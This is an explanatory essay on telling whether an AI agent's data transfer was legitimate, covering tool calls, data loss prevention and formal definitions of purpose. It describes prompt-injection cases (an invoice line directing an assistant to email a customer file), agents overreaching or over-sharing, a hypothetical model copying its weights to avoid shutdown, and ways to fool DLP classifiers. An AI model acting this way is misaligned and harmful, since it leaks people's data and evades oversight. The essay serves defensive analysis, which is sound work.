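# Telling the Intent Behind an AI Agent's API Call from the Data Movement It Produces

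## AI agents, their tool calls and whose intent is in question

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing and calling software tools to carry out a task. Companies connect agents to mailboxes, file stores, databases and payment systems, and the agents then move data on people's behalf, for example by forwarding a report or uploading a file to a supplier. Ordinary logs record which file went from which account to which address. Data loss prevention (DLP) software, which many companies use to stop sensitive data from leaving, relies on much the same facts. Those facts don't include the reason for the transfer, which can determine whether it was legitimate work or theft.

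### From a request to a tool call

A language model produces text and cannot run anything by itself. *How tool use works*, in Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, describes tool use as a contract between the model and the application around it. The application lists the available operations and the required format of their inputs, and the model determines when to request one. A tool call, or API call, is a request that specifies an operation and its arguments. Usually, the application runs the operation, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which either requests another tool or answers.

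Suppose that a finance manager has an assistant of this kind and types: "Send the Q3 customer file to our accountant." The model's context, meaning all the text it works from at that moment, holds the developer's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the manager's sentence. The model asks for a file search, the application returns three file names, and the model picks one. It asks for the accountant's entry in the address book and gets an address. Then it writes this:

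```json
{
  "id": "call_07",
  "name": "send_email",
  "input": {
    "to": "accountant@ledger.example",
    "subject": "Q3 figures",
    "body": "Here are the Q3 figures.",
    "attachments": ["customers_q3.xlsx"]
  }
}
```

The application sends the email and reports success, and the model tells the manager that the file has gone.

The three outer fields, which follow the format in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, are an identifier that matches the result to the request, the name of the tool, and the input. None of them records who wanted the email or what it was for. The model may write a sentence of explanation next to the call, but the mail server never receives it. A developer could add a "reason" argument for the model to fill in, but the model could write an equally fluent reason after following an instruction it should have ignored.

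Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write one turn of the loop as

*aₜ* ~ *f*( · | *p*, *Tr*ₜ₋₁, *M*ₜ )

Here *aₜ* is the action at step *t*, either a tool call or a message to the user. The model *f* samples it given the user's prompt *p*, the trajectory *Tr* of earlier actions and their results, and the memory *M* that the agent keeps between sessions. The prompt, trajectory and memory can all shape a tool call, but very little of them can be read from the call itself.

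### One email, four histories

The customer file lists each of the company's customers, with their contact details and revenue for the quarter. The accountant works for an outside firm. The assistant is allowed to read the file and send email, and it can come to make the call above in at least four ways.

- Plain request. The manager asks for the customer file to go to the accountant, company policy allows it, and the agent sends it.
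- Totals only. The manager writes "send our accountant the Q3 totals". The agent finds the customer file, which has the totals on its last sheet, and attaches the whole thing.
- Planted line. The manager asks the agent to enter this week's invoices. One of them comes from an attacker who has taken over the accountant's mailbox, and a line in small print tells any assistant reading it to email the Q3 customer file to the accountant before going on. The agent does so.
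- Forbidden request. The manager types exactly what she typed in the plain request, but a rule in the company's compliance system bars customer-level records from going to outside firms. She has forgotten the rule, and the agent has never had it in its context.

All four end in the same file, sender, recipient and covering note. Siu and colleagues make the general point with a command to delete a file, which is legitimate clean-up in one setting and destruction of data in another although the text of the command does not change. They gather what separates such cases into an execution context:

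*Cₜ* = (*p*, *Tr*ₜ₋₁, *M*ₜ, *E*ₜ, *S*ₐᵤₜₕ,ₜ, *G*)

The first three terms are the model's inputs. The others are the state *E* of the surrounding systems, the set *S*ₐᵤₜₕ of sources (users, system processes) that count as authenticated at that moment, and a graph *G* of which sources may access or pass information to which others. Two runs can produce the same *aₜ* but differ in *Cₜ*, so any check that receives only *aₜ* must return the same result for both.

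The four histories differ in different terms of *Cₜ*, so what a better-informed check would need depends on the case. The manager's own message is enough to distinguish the plain request from the totals-only case. For the planted line, a check also needs the invoice, or at least some way of knowing that the instruction did not come from her. The forbidden request is harder still, because its prompt, trajectory and memory can match those of the plain request word for word. Only the company's rules, which belong in *G*, distinguish the two, so someone who understood the entire conversation perfectly would still get that case wrong half the time.

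### Whose intent, and why permission does not settle it

Intent here means what a particular party is trying to bring about, so "Was this email intended?" can't be answered without specifying the party. The relevant parties are the organisation, which sets policy; the developer, who wrote the assistant's instructions and gave it tools; the user; the agent; and the attacker, if there is one.

| History | Organisation | Developer | User | Agent | Attacker |
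|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | Allows it | Yes, the assistant exists for this | Yes | Yes, as the task | None |
| Totals only | Has no rule against it | No, the assistant should send what the user names | No | Yes, as a way to help | None |
| Planted line | No | No | No | Yes, on the attacker's instruction | Yes |
| Forbidden request | No | Yes, as far as the configuration goes | Yes | Yes, as the task | None |

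People disagree about whether a language model has intentions in the sense that a person does, so "the agent's intent" here means only the outcome that the agent's steps work toward. Even with this limited definition, the agent column is not much use to a monitor, because every row says "yes".

Some of the other columns conflict, so a system that checks calls has to rank them. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, a Microsoft paper by Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026), puts organisational intent first, then the intent behind the agent's assigned role, then the developer's. A lower source may fill in what a higher one leaves open, but it may not authorise what a higher one prohibits. The paper excludes the user's intent from the trusted set, since a user's request may be mistaken or malicious, and tests it against the other three. Under this ranking, the system would refuse the manager's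 forbidden request. The ranking helps less with the totals-only case, where sending a customer file to the accountant fits the assistant's role well enough and only the manager's message shows that the assistant sent too much. An authorised purpose, meaning the purpose a call is checked against, therefore has to draw on both the organisation's rules and the user's request.

A call's purpose is the end it serves, whereas intent belongs to a party. What makes an action serve an end is a harder question with its own literature. In the example with the planted line, the manager wants her invoices entered, but the call serves the attacker. In the totals-only history, her intent and the call's purpose agree, since both are to get the quarter's figures to the accountant, but the call carries far more than that purpose needs. A check that tested only whether the email was related to her goal would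 probably let it through.

Permission, by contrast, attaches to accounts and resources, and the assistant's rights to read the file and send mail are the same in all four histories. Copty and colleagues write that an authorised tool call may still violate intent if the agent makes it for an unintended purpose. An agent may also have permissions that its user lacks. In an example from Siu and colleagues, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The agent has access to the HR database but the employee does not, so if the agent answers, it gives the employee the benefit of its own access rights. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem.

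The right to read a file also does not determine who else may have it. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) uses the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that privacy depends on whether a flow of information respects the norms of the setting in which people shared it. Those norms cover the recipient and the terms of transmission as well as the content. An item can be appropriate for the family group but not for a colleague, and a label of "secret" or "not secret" cannot record that difference. Likewise, the customer file may be appropriate to send to the accountant for reconciling revenue, but not to a marketing agency that the company also employs.

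### How a call comes to be unauthorised

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes an approval system for the company's coding agent, gives four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may be overeager, make an honest mistake, or be manipulated by a prompt injection, or its model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own.

Overeager behaviour, or overreach, is when an agent tries to help its user but goes beyond what the user authorised. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang et al., 2026) measured how often overreach happens on ordinary coding requests with no attacker. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder, and it deletes the only copy of the production credentials along with the rubbish.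 Across 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, the rates depended heavily on the software around the model. OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, overreached in 0.2 to 4.5% of runs, compared with 5.4 to 27.7% for three more permissive products. The wording of the request also mattered. Removing a paragraph that spelled out the scope of the user's consent raised Claude Code's rate from zero to 17.1% on matched scenarios. *SNARE* (2026), which builds scenarios to elicit overreach, reports it in 19.51% of benign tasks across a grid of four agents and five models.

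Those are mostly deletions and edits. Goel and Gurevych study over-sharing, which is the failure in the totals-only history. They gave 15 agents 117 office and household tasks in which some items in view had to go into the message and others had to stay out. Twelve of the 15 leaked in more than half the scenarios, and the average leak rate was 67.9%. These rates are high by construction, because the search that generated the scenarios favoured ones in which stand-in models had both done the task and leaked. Goel and Gurevych read them as a ranking of agents rather than a forecast for deployment. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7% of scenarios and included the required items in 81.2%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked in 98.3% and included them in 96.6%. Agents can evidently do most of these tasks without leaking as often as most of them did.

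An agent can also send the same email by mistake. It confuses the customer file with the totals sheet, perhaps because of the file's name, and attaches the wrong one. This agent is wrong about which file it is attaching, whereas the overreaching agent knows which file it is but misjudges how far its authority extends. Clearer file names would prevent the mistake but not the overreach.

In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in content that the agent reads, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its user. Language models are vulnerable to this because they work directly on text and have no formal way to tell instructions from data (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *AgentDojo*). The line in the invoice and the manager's request reach the model in one conversation. In Anthropic's format, the application even returns tool results inside a message with the role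 of "user", though in a block marked as a result. Some outside instructions are legitimate, such as "bake at 350°F" when the agent has been told to follow a recipe from a website. Siu and colleagues therefore call something an indirect injection only if the instruction came from an unauthenticated source and the resulting action does not serve the user's objective.

Some injections alter only the arguments of a tool call, not the choice of tool. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, describe a user who asks an agent to debug an application and email a report to a teammate. A line planted in a log file gets the agent to add the contents of a credentials file to the report. The user asked for an email to that teammate, so the operation and recipient are correct, and the only problem is in the body.

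Much of the evidence on injection comes from AgentDojo, a test environment that Debenedetti and colleagues built. Agents do office-style tasks in simulated email, banking, travel and Slack accounts that contain instructions planted to divert them. The first version paired 97 user tasks with attacker goals to make 629 security cases, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 combinations. Ordinary code then checks the accounts to see whether the user's task and the attacker's were completed, which avoids relying on a second model that the same injection might fool. A good score is evidence about the planted line but provides little evidence about the totals-only case, because the suite tests whether an attacker can divert an agent, not whether the agent misjudges its scope unprompted.

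The remaining cause is a model with a goal of its own. Siu and colleagues place the source of the instruction inside the agent in this case. Their example is a cooking assistant that copies its own weights to an outside server to avoid being shut down. Such a model could also send the customer file to the accountant for a purpose nobody gave it, and the call would look the same. Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice, but that remark covered its models in the period of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and should not be applied to later ones.

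The forbidden request fits none of the four well. Nobody attacked the agent, and it did exactly what its user asked. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, study this situation at the software company Atlassian. In their leading example, a user asks an assistant to share everything in an onboarding folder with a new engineer, and one of the three files is a headcount-planning document that HR put there and restricted to HR and management. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, committed the violation in 54 to 59 of 60 such cases, or 90 to 98%. The test cases keep every trace of the policy out of the files and messages that the model sees, so these rates do not estimate how often such violations happen in an office. They are also weak evidence about the models' judgement, because the models had no access to the system containing the fact that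 would have changed their answer.

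## How data loss prevention decides, and why purpose is not among its inputs

Companies can write the kind of rule the agent lacked in the forbidden request into a DLP system. The system works outside the agent, so it can enforce the rule even if the agent has never read it. Trellix's *What Is DLP and How Does It Work?*, a vendor's page, repeats the analyst firm Gartner's definition: DLP inspects content and analyses context in messages, network traffic, managed devices and storage, then responds according to policy. The decision takes four steps. A sensor intercepts the data, a recogniser identifies it, a rule combines the result with facts about the sender and destination, and the system carries out the action the rule specifies.

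### Where the sensors sit

DLP products monitor networks, cloud services and endpoints (laptops, phones and servers), according to IT Brew's *Is data leak prevention built for AI?* Email usually has its own checkpoint at the mail server. Whether the assistant's email to the accountant reaches a sensor depends on which of these the company has installed.

| Sensor | Data that reaches it | The assistant's email |
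|---|---|---|
| Endpoint software | Files that someone copies to a USB drive, prints or uploads from that machine | Only if the assistant runs on a monitored machine |
| Mail server | Messages and attachments that go through the company's mail system | Yes |
| Network proxy | Web requests that the company routes through it | Only if the assistant's own traffic takes that route |
| Cloud connector | Files in services such as SharePoint, with their sharing settings | It can scan the customer file in storage but cannot stop the email |

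A proxy has the most work to do, because web requests come in many formats. Cloudflare's *Beyond the ban* (2025) describes how the company's own product handles them. The proxy matches each request to a known application, such as ChatGPT, and then to an operation within that application, such as sending a prompt. The match determines which decoder the DLP engine uses and where in the request it looks for the prompt. ChatGPT returns its replies in fragments, so the engine has to join them before scanning. Each application needs its own mapping, and the product launched with four.

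### How the system recognises data

The oldest method matches a pattern and then checks the match. To find card numbers, a scanner looks for strings of 16 digits and runs the Luhn test on each. It doubles every second digit from the right, subtracts nine from any result above nine, adds the results to the remaining digits, and accepts the string if the total is a multiple of ten. About one random string in ten passes, so the scanner also looks for nearby evidence such as the word "expiry". According to Microsoft, its DLP product Purview follows the same sequence, first matching keywords and regular expressions, then validating the match with a function, then looking for secondary matches nearby.

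Patterns don't help much with customer names, which have no fixed format. A company can detect those with exact data matching. The company exports its customer table, the system stores a hash (a short code computed from the value) of each entry, and the scanner hashes the words in outgoing files and checks for matches. Document fingerprinting similarly detects whole documents. The system records the characteristic text of a standard contract or form, and a filled-in copy matches because most of that text is still there.

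Trained classifiers learn from examples to recognize a type of document, and Microsoft (2022) announced machine-learning features of this kind for Purview. In the remaining method, a person or an automatic rule attaches a sensitivity label such as "Confidential" to a file, and the DLP system reads the label instead of the contents.

### The rule, the action and the accountant's email

Microsoft's *Data loss prevention Exchange conditions and actions reference* divides a rule into conditions, which select the items it applies to, and actions, which determine what happens to them. Of the ten conditions that Microsoft says its customers use most, four describe the content or how someone shared it, three describe the sender and three describe the recipient, but no condition covers why someone is sending the item.

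Suppose the finance manager's company lets its accountant have customer records but no other outside firm. An administrator might write:

```
IF    the attachment matches 50 or more rows of the customer table
AND   the recipient is outside the company
AND   the recipient's domain is not ledger.example
THEN  block the message and alert the security team
ELSE  allow it and log it
```

The assistant's email reaches the mail server, which passes the workbook to the scanner. The scanner finds hundreds of matching rows. The recipient is outside the company, but the exception in the third line covers her domain, so the email goes out and the system writes a log entry. The same happens for the plain request, the totals-only request and the line planted in the invoice. If the administrator deletes the exception, the system blocks all three, including the one the manager wanted and the company allows.

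DLP handles the forbidden request better, because a rule without the exception fully expresses the company's ban. The same is true of any prohibition that depends only on what the data is and where it is going. DLP can't fully express a rule such as "customer records may go to the accountant, but only for reconciling revenue", because it has no condition for the purpose of a transfer.

The actions can be milder than an outright block. Packt's *Implementing DLP for Workloads* lists a warning to the user, a block that the user may or may not be able to override, quarantine and encryption. Outlook can also delay a message so that its sender can reconsider. Several of these actions depend on a person at a screen. If the assistant calls the mail server directly, no Outlook window opens and nobody reads the warning, although a block still works. Cybersecurity Insiders' *AI Risk and Readiness Report*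 (2026), which the security vendor Netskope distributes, states that agents' API calls finish before any human reviews them.

### Coverage: the call never reaches a sensor

People who say DLP cannot handle agents usually conflate three failures. The call may never reach a sensor. It may reach one in a form that the recogniser doesn't match. Or the system may inspect and recognise everything correctly but still be unable to distinguish a legitimate transfer from an illegitimate one.

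Coverage fails if the accountant has a client portal and the assistant, running on a cloud provider's servers, uploads the customer file straight to the portal's API, because neither the mail server nor the software on the manager's laptop receives anything. In Help Net Security's *Your AI agents are moving sensitive data. Do you know where?*, Gidi Cohen, who runs the DLP vendor Bonfy.AI, says that agents work inside Microsoft, Google and Salesforce services and often belong to no particular user session. Cohen has a product to sell, but the location of the sensors supports his point. DLP rules would still apply to an agent's web request from a running program if the company forced that program's traffic through a proxy that could decrypt and decode it, so a blog post by moto-westai goes too far in claiming that such requests never touch the rules. Coverage is an engineering problem that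 companies can fix by putting a sensor on the route.

Microsoft 365 Copilot's chat can search a user's mail and summarise what it finds, and a DLP rule can exclude anything labelled "Confidential". In early 2026, a fault let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes Microsoft's service advisory (CW1226324), in which the company blamed a "code issue". Customers first reported the fault on 21 January, the advisory is dated 3 February, and a fix was rolling out by 10 February.

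Microsoft confirmed to the press that Copilot Chat could return content from confidential emails that a user had written and that were stored in those two folders. It said nobody gained access to information "they weren't already authorized to see". ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* and Knutsson's *Why the Microsoft 365 Copilot bug matters for data security* both include this statement. Knutsson also noted that Microsoft had not disclosed how many organisations the fault affected.

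The emails had the right label and the administrators had written the right rule. Items in other folders do not appear to have been affected, and when Office365ITPros tested a labelled message after the fix, Copilot acknowledged the message but withheld its content. The fault was therefore that the check had stopped covering two folders, not that it failed to recognize the label. The rule also does not consider purpose, since it excludes confidential mail from Copilot whatever the user wants it for. Microsoft said that its data protection policies "remained intact", which can be true only of the policies as written, because Copilot did not apply them to those two folders.

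Authorised access can still be very broad. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, reports for Fortune that Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to open, and that security experts worry about how much that includes.

### Recognition: the data no longer matches

A scanner that compares text with stored text can miss information that a language model has reworded. Suppose the assistant reads the customer file and, instead of attaching it, writes in the email, "The hospital group and the ferry operator now bring in 40% of our revenue, and the ferry operator is three months behind." That sentence could do more damage than most rows of the spreadsheet, but it has no card number or customer name to match and shares no text with any fingerprinted document. The email is new, so it has no label unless something copies the file's label to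 it, which some systems do by tracking labels inside the agent.

DLP rules can also miss sensitive data when an agent recombines it. In an example from moto-westai, an agent takes salary ranges from an HR database, adds headcount by department and market data, and sends the spreadsheet to an outside consultant. The company allowed every step, but the combination reveals its salary structure. A DLP rule written for any one of the inputs might not match the spreadsheet.

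Data loss prevention also has more mundane gaps. Microsoft states that, for warnings in Outlook, Purview processes only the first 4 MB of a message and classifies at most 2 MB of attachments. Unlabelled files pass any rule that depends on labels. Microsoft plans to narrow that gap for its Cowork assistant with a control that excludes emails and files already classified as sensitive, even when they have no label. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) gives January 2027 as the estimated date.

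Classifiers that work on meaning can catch some of the rewritten material. Cloudflare runs several models, including a specialised detector of personally identifiable information (PII) and a general language model, Llama3-70B. It warns that the general model can misclassify a customer's address if the words "this is not PII" accompany it. An attacker who can influence the text can therefore influence the classifier. Still, better models should make fewer of these errors, and a recogniser could in principle identify the sentence about the ferry operator as customer data.

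It is hard to say how much these gaps matter in practice. Cloud Security Alliance's *DLP in the AI Era* (October 2026) surveyed 433 IT and security professionals. Among those whose organisations had experienced data loss, 16% said DLP had blocked their most significant incident before data left. IT Brew reports the figure as a share of "detections", a broader claim than the Alliance's, and adds that companies caught just over a third of incidents after the data had gone. Only 29% of respondents could routinely produce a 30-day report of sensitive data sent to generative AI tools.

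The survey's partner and sponsor was Jazz, a DLP company that calls rule-based DLP "broken" and advertises its own product as understanding context and intent. The question may also have lowered the figure, since a respondent whose DLP system stopped everything in time might not report any data loss. The 29% suggests poor coverage, or at least poor record-keeping. But the published summary doesn't divide the incidents by cause, so the 16% could come from any mixture of missing sensors, failed recognition, rules that only log, and transfers that looked legitimate.

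### Purpose: identical observations

Even if every call passed a sensor and the system always identified the customer file correctly, it would still let through the email prompted by the planted line along with the one sent in response to a plain request, because the two emails have the same content, sender and destination.

The argument can be put exactly. Let *h* be a history, meaning everything that led to a transfer, and let φ(*h*) be everything the DLP system receives about it. A rule is a function *d* that takes the observation φ(*h*) and returns a probability of blocking, which for an ordinary rule is 0 or 1. Then

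if φ(*h*₁) = φ(*h*₂), then *d*(φ(*h*₁)) = *d*(φ(*h*₂)).

Only the input to *d* matters here, whether *d* is three lines of configuration or the largest language model available. A new sensor or a better classifier changes φ and can separate two histories that used to give the same observation. But if the histories differ only in why someone sent the file, a more accurate description of the file will still be identical in both.

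To see what this costs, suppose that over some years the company's DLP system handles 1,000 such emails to the accountant, all with the same observation. In 990 the manager asked for the customer file to go. In the other 10 she didn't. If the system blocks each email with probability *q*, the expected number of wrong decisions is

990*q* + 10(1 − *q*) = 10 + 980*q*.

That is smallest at *q* = 0, so the best rule on this evidence is to allow everything.

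| Rule | Legitimate emails blocked | Unauthorised emails let through | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow all | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Block half at random | 495 (expected) | 5 (expected) | 500 (expected) |
| Block all | 990 | 0 | 990 |

If a share *p* of the transfers that produce the same observation is unauthorised, no rule can have an expected error rate below the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*, which here is 1%. This product reaches that 1% by missing every unauthorised email, so its false-negative rate is 100% and its false-positive rate is zero. Changing *q* lowers one rate by exactly as much as it raises the other, so the two always add up to 100%, as they would for a coin toss.

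The two errors may not be equally harmful. If a leak does more than 99 times as much harm to the company as a wrongly blocked email, the company should block all 1,000. Companies do make choices like this, for instance when they forbid file transfers to a whole class of recipients, but they are then giving up a channel rather than detecting misuse of it.

Real emails are never quite identical, because they go out at different times and have different covering notes. The bound applies separately to each group of transfers that share an observation, and a difference between emails helps only if it correlates with purpose. If the planted-line emails leave at the same hours as the others, including the timestamp in φ splits the 1,000 emails into smaller groups without making any email easier to judge.

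A human analyst who sees only the file name, the sender and the recipient in the alert has the same information as the software, and can do no better on average. If she calls the manager and asks about the purpose, she can do much better, because she then has evidence that the DLP system never had.

### What would break the tie

Suppose seven of the 10 unauthorised emails are totals-only cases and the other three are planted-line cases. Each kind of extra evidence then removes a different part of the error.

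- The manager's request, read correctly, separates all 10, so the lowest possible error falls to zero.
- Reliable knowledge of where the instruction came from separates the three planted lines. The totals-only emails stay mixed with the legitimate ones, so the lowest possible error is seven.
- A reply from the manager to "Shall I send the whole customer file to the accountant?" would settle all 10 if she reads the question. It would also interrupt her 990 times for nothing.

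These are ideal cases, and actual evidence has errors. A warning signal that appears on 90% of the unauthorised emails and only 1% of the legitimate ones is strong, but blocking every email it marks would cause slightly more errors than allowing everything. Of the 1,000 emails, it marks nine of the 10 unauthorised ones and, on average, 9.9 of the 990 legitimate ones. Blocking these gives 9.9 wrongful blocks and one miss, or 10.9 errors, compared with 10 if everything is allowed. Because legitimate emails are 99 times as common as unauthorised ones, blocking reduces errors only if the signal is more than 99 times as likely to appear on an unauthorised email as on a legitimate one.

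The signal is still useful. If a wrongful block counts as 1 unit of harm and a miss as 10, blocking the marked emails cuts the total harm from 100 to 19.9. An analyst could also ask about the 19 or so marked emails, nearly half of them bad, which is a far better use of her time than asking about all 1,000. But software should act on the signal alone only if it is very strong.

### Context as indirect evidence

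DLP vendors could fairly reply that the argument applies to a simpler product than the ones they sell. Besides content, sender and destination, modern DLP uses the user's role, past behaviour, the history of the data and sometimes the user's own explanation. These inputs enlarge φ, so the proof doesn't rule out that they help. How much each one helps depends on how closely it corresponds to purpose.

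The simplest proxy for purpose is the user's role. Cloudflare has a category it calls "intent", which covers what the user wants from an AI tool's reply. It classifies "Tell me Jane Doe's address and date of birth" as intent to obtain personal information, and an administrator can block such prompts for engineering, marketing, product and finance staff but allow them for HR. The category identifies what kind of thing the user is asking for, but not why she wants it. An HR employee who needs the address for a pay review and one who is looking for a former partner can send the same prompt. The rule allows both, although being in HR only makes a legitimate purpose more likely.

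Behavioural analytics compares an action with what is normal for the account. IT Brew cites a Gartner report saying that DLP vendors use it, together with language models, to find anomalous data movements, and Microsoft's Adaptive Protection feature adjusts controls according to risk. The method is good at catching an employee who downloads 10,000 files the week before resigning, but it is much less useful in the accountant's case. If she receives the customer file every quarter, a planted instruction that sends it once more in the right week looks normal, while the first legitimate transfer to a new auditor looks unusual. The overlap between unusual and illegitimate transfers varies by channel, and an attacker who knows the routine can stay within it.

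Agents are harder to judge against a baseline because a baseline needs a history. In his interview with Help Net Security, Cohen discusses an agent that starts, finishes its job and disappears within 30 seconds. He concludes that long-term behaviour can't be the basis for judging it, and would look instead at the content, the destination and whoever is behind the agent. That is sensible for a short-lived agent, but those facts were identical in the 1,000 emails.

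Data lineage records where data came from and what happened to it on the way. It also helps with recognition, because it can show what a check at the exit misses, such as that a paragraph in an email began as rows in the customer file. Help Net Security's *Cyberhaven launches Agentic Data Security to track and control AI data use* describes a product that extends lineage to agents. According to the vendor, it captures prompts, tool calls, file reads and reasoning traces, and ties each action to the person or system behind it. The announcement gives no error rates.

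For the planted line, such a record would show that the assistant opened an invoice, then the customer file, and then sent the email. That order suggests the planted line led to the email, but it doesn't establish which text the model acted on. An honest run could have the same order if the manager had asked for both jobs at once. The captured prompt is stronger evidence because it adds the manager's own words, which were missing from the data movement, so the 1,000 observations are no longer identical. Lineage only provides the evidence, so products sold as intent-aware DLP use a second model to compare her words with the call.

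Justification prompts come closest to asking about purpose. The system blocks a message until the user gives a business reason for sending it. If an agent answers the prompt, the reason comes from the same model that may have followed the planted instruction. If the manager answers, she can say that she never asked for the email, provided the prompt identifies the attachment clearly and she isn't in the habit of clicking through. With 99 legitimate emails for every bad one, she has probably formed that habit.

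Her answer is also evidence only of her own intent. In the forbidden request, she would give a truthful business reason, release the email, and send the customer records to a firm the company doesn't allow to have them. To enforce that rule, the administrator needs a block she can't override.

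## What makes an action count as being for a purpose

When the manager gives a business reason for releasing an email, she is claiming that the email serves a purpose the company accepts. Checking this claim requires a test for whether an action is for a given purpose. Hospitals and banks needed such a test long before language models could call tools. The American health privacy law HIPAA lets hospital staff use a patient's records for treatment and billing but not for gossip, and Bank of America's privacy policy lets employees see customer information "for business purposes only". Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011), in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, pointed out that earlier enforcement methods all started from actions already labelled with a purpose and included no way to choose the label.

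### Purpose as part of a plan

Tschantz and colleagues define an action as being for a purpose if someone chose it while planning to achieve that purpose. They develop this definition through the example of a hospital physician who takes an X-ray and forwards the patient's record, for a new kind of test, to a private practice that he owns. He describes this as treatment, but he also makes money from the referral.

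An action is for a purpose only if it contributes to that purpose. If the doctor could have left out the referral, kept his other actions the same and served the purpose equally well, then the referral was not for that purpose. By this standard, the email prompted by the planted line in the invoice was not for the manager's purpose, because the agent would have entered her invoices just as well without it. The action doesn't have to succeed. If the test finds nothing, the doctor may still have sent the record in order to reach a diagnosis. The action doesn't have to be necessary either, since he might have been able to use another specialist instead.

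The formal version is a Markov decision process, a standard model of planning under uncertainty:

*m* = ⟨*S*, *A*, *t*, *r*, γ⟩

Here *S* is the set of states the world can be in and *A* the set of actions. The function *t*(*s*, *a*) gives the probability of each next state after action *a* in state *s*. The reward *r*(*s*, *a*) is a number for how well that action serves the purpose in that state, and γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Each purpose has its own *r*. A strategy σ picks an action for every state, and its value from state *s* is

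*V*(σ, *s*) = *r*(*s*, σ(*s*)) + γ Σ *t*(*s*, σ(*s*))(*s*′) · *V*(σ, *s*′)

with the sum running over the possible next states *s*′. To plan for a purpose is to adopt a strategy that maximises this value from every state. Discounting penalises a useless action that delays a reward, but it has no effect on useless actions after the last reward. Tschantz and colleagues therefore add an action called "Stop" and discard any optimal strategy that carries on when stopping would have been as good.

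In their example, the X-ray shows the problem clearly with probability 0.9, and the physician can diagnose it at once. Otherwise he has to refer the X-ray to his practice, whose test works 80% of the time. A diagnosis is worth 12. If he refers a clear X-ray, the diagnosis comes one step later and is worth only 12γ, so no optimal plan for treatment includes that referral.

### Comparing a log with the best plans

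An auditor enforcing "only for treatment" works out *B*, the set of action sequences that an optimal planner for treatment could produce, and *H*, the set of sequences that could have left the log she has. If the log is complete, *H* has one member. If it records only data movements, *H* may contain all four histories of the accountant's email. Her verdict depends on whether *B* and *H* overlap and on the kind of rule.

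| Rule | *H* and *B* have nothing in common | *H* and *B* overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Only for this purpose | Violated | Undecided |
| Not for this purpose | Obeyed | Undecided |

A log proves a violation if it shows that the physician referred a clear X-ray. Referring an unclear X-ray is consistent with treatment, but a physician interested only in the fee would have done the same. Tschantz and colleagues call this "tenable deniability" and consider it practically impossible to prove compliance with an only-for rule. In their example, every referral is worth 9 for profit, even when the X-ray is clear, so a profit-seeker would refer clear X-rays too, and over enough patients his log would show a violation. These numbers don't support their further claim that the physician's whole strategy would fit profit as well as treatment.

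The same three researchers turned the procedure into a working program. It computes the best value achievable from each state in the model, then flags any logged step that falls short of that value or does no better than stopping. Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2012), in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, report that one audit on a laptop took 1.3 to 27 seconds for a model with 1,088 states and between about four minutes and 70 minutes for one with 16,250. Those models covered one physician deciding whether to study, treat a patient or read a record. An assistant with a mailbox, a file store and an address book can be in far more states, and somebody would have to write down how every action changes them.

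### The customer file as a worked example

Suppose the company lets customer data go to the accountant's firm only for the audit, and the firm also sells marketing services. The agent can send the totals or the full file, so there is one state and one decision. The auditor gives each action a value for each purpose. She does this first assuming that the accountant only needs to check the quarter's revenue, and then assuming that the accountant has to trace individual invoices to customers.

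| Purpose | Send totals | Send full file | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit, revenue check | 9 | 6 | Totals |
| Audit, tracing invoices | 3 | 9 | Full file |
| Marketing | 1 | 8 | Full file |

With the first set of audit values, an agent planning for the audit sends the totals. A log showing the full file is therefore inconsistent with the permitted purpose, and the auditor can report a violation. When the audit involves tracing invoices, sending the full file is the best action for both the audit and marketing, so she cannot tell from the same log which purpose the agent was planning for.

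The transfer was the same in both cases, but the verdict changed because the auditor changed her view of what an audit needs. If her values are wrong, her verdict will be too. She could learn which purpose to model from an intent profile, a written statement of what an agent is for, but somebody still has to decide how well each action serves that purpose.

The first verdict is also rather harsh, because an agent that sent the full file, worth 6 out of 9 for the audit, may have planned badly. Tschantz and colleagues concede that their definition is too strict for people, since nobody always finds the best plan. An only-for rule will therefore flag honest work that was badly planned. A not-for rule will instead miss some violations. If the agent sent a customer list worth 7 for marketing instead of the full file worth 8, the list would not be the best marketing action, so sending it would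 not be flagged.

Mixed motives are harder still. Suppose an agent gives the audit a weight of *w* and marketing a weight of 1 − *w*. On the first set of values, the totals score 1 + 8*w* and the full file scores 8 − 2*w*, so the agent sends the full file whenever *w* is below 0.7, even if it cares about the audit twice as much as about marketing. One test is whether the agent would have acted the same way without the marketing motive, but Tschantz and colleagues found a case where this test gives an odd answer. A traveller has a business meeting in New York and a paid lecture in Washington. He would drive to either one alone, but to attend both he has to fly to both. He would have taken neither flight if he had only one engagement, so the test counts each flight as being for both, and the lecture's organisers would seem to owe him for the flight to New York.

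### Whether people use the word this way

Some earlier methods counted an action as being for a purpose only if it furthered that purpose. To compare this interpretation with their own, Tschantz and colleagues surveyed people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. They planned to pay 200 participants 50 cents each. They received 207 completed surveys and excluded 20 people who got basic facts about the scenarios wrong, leaving 187.

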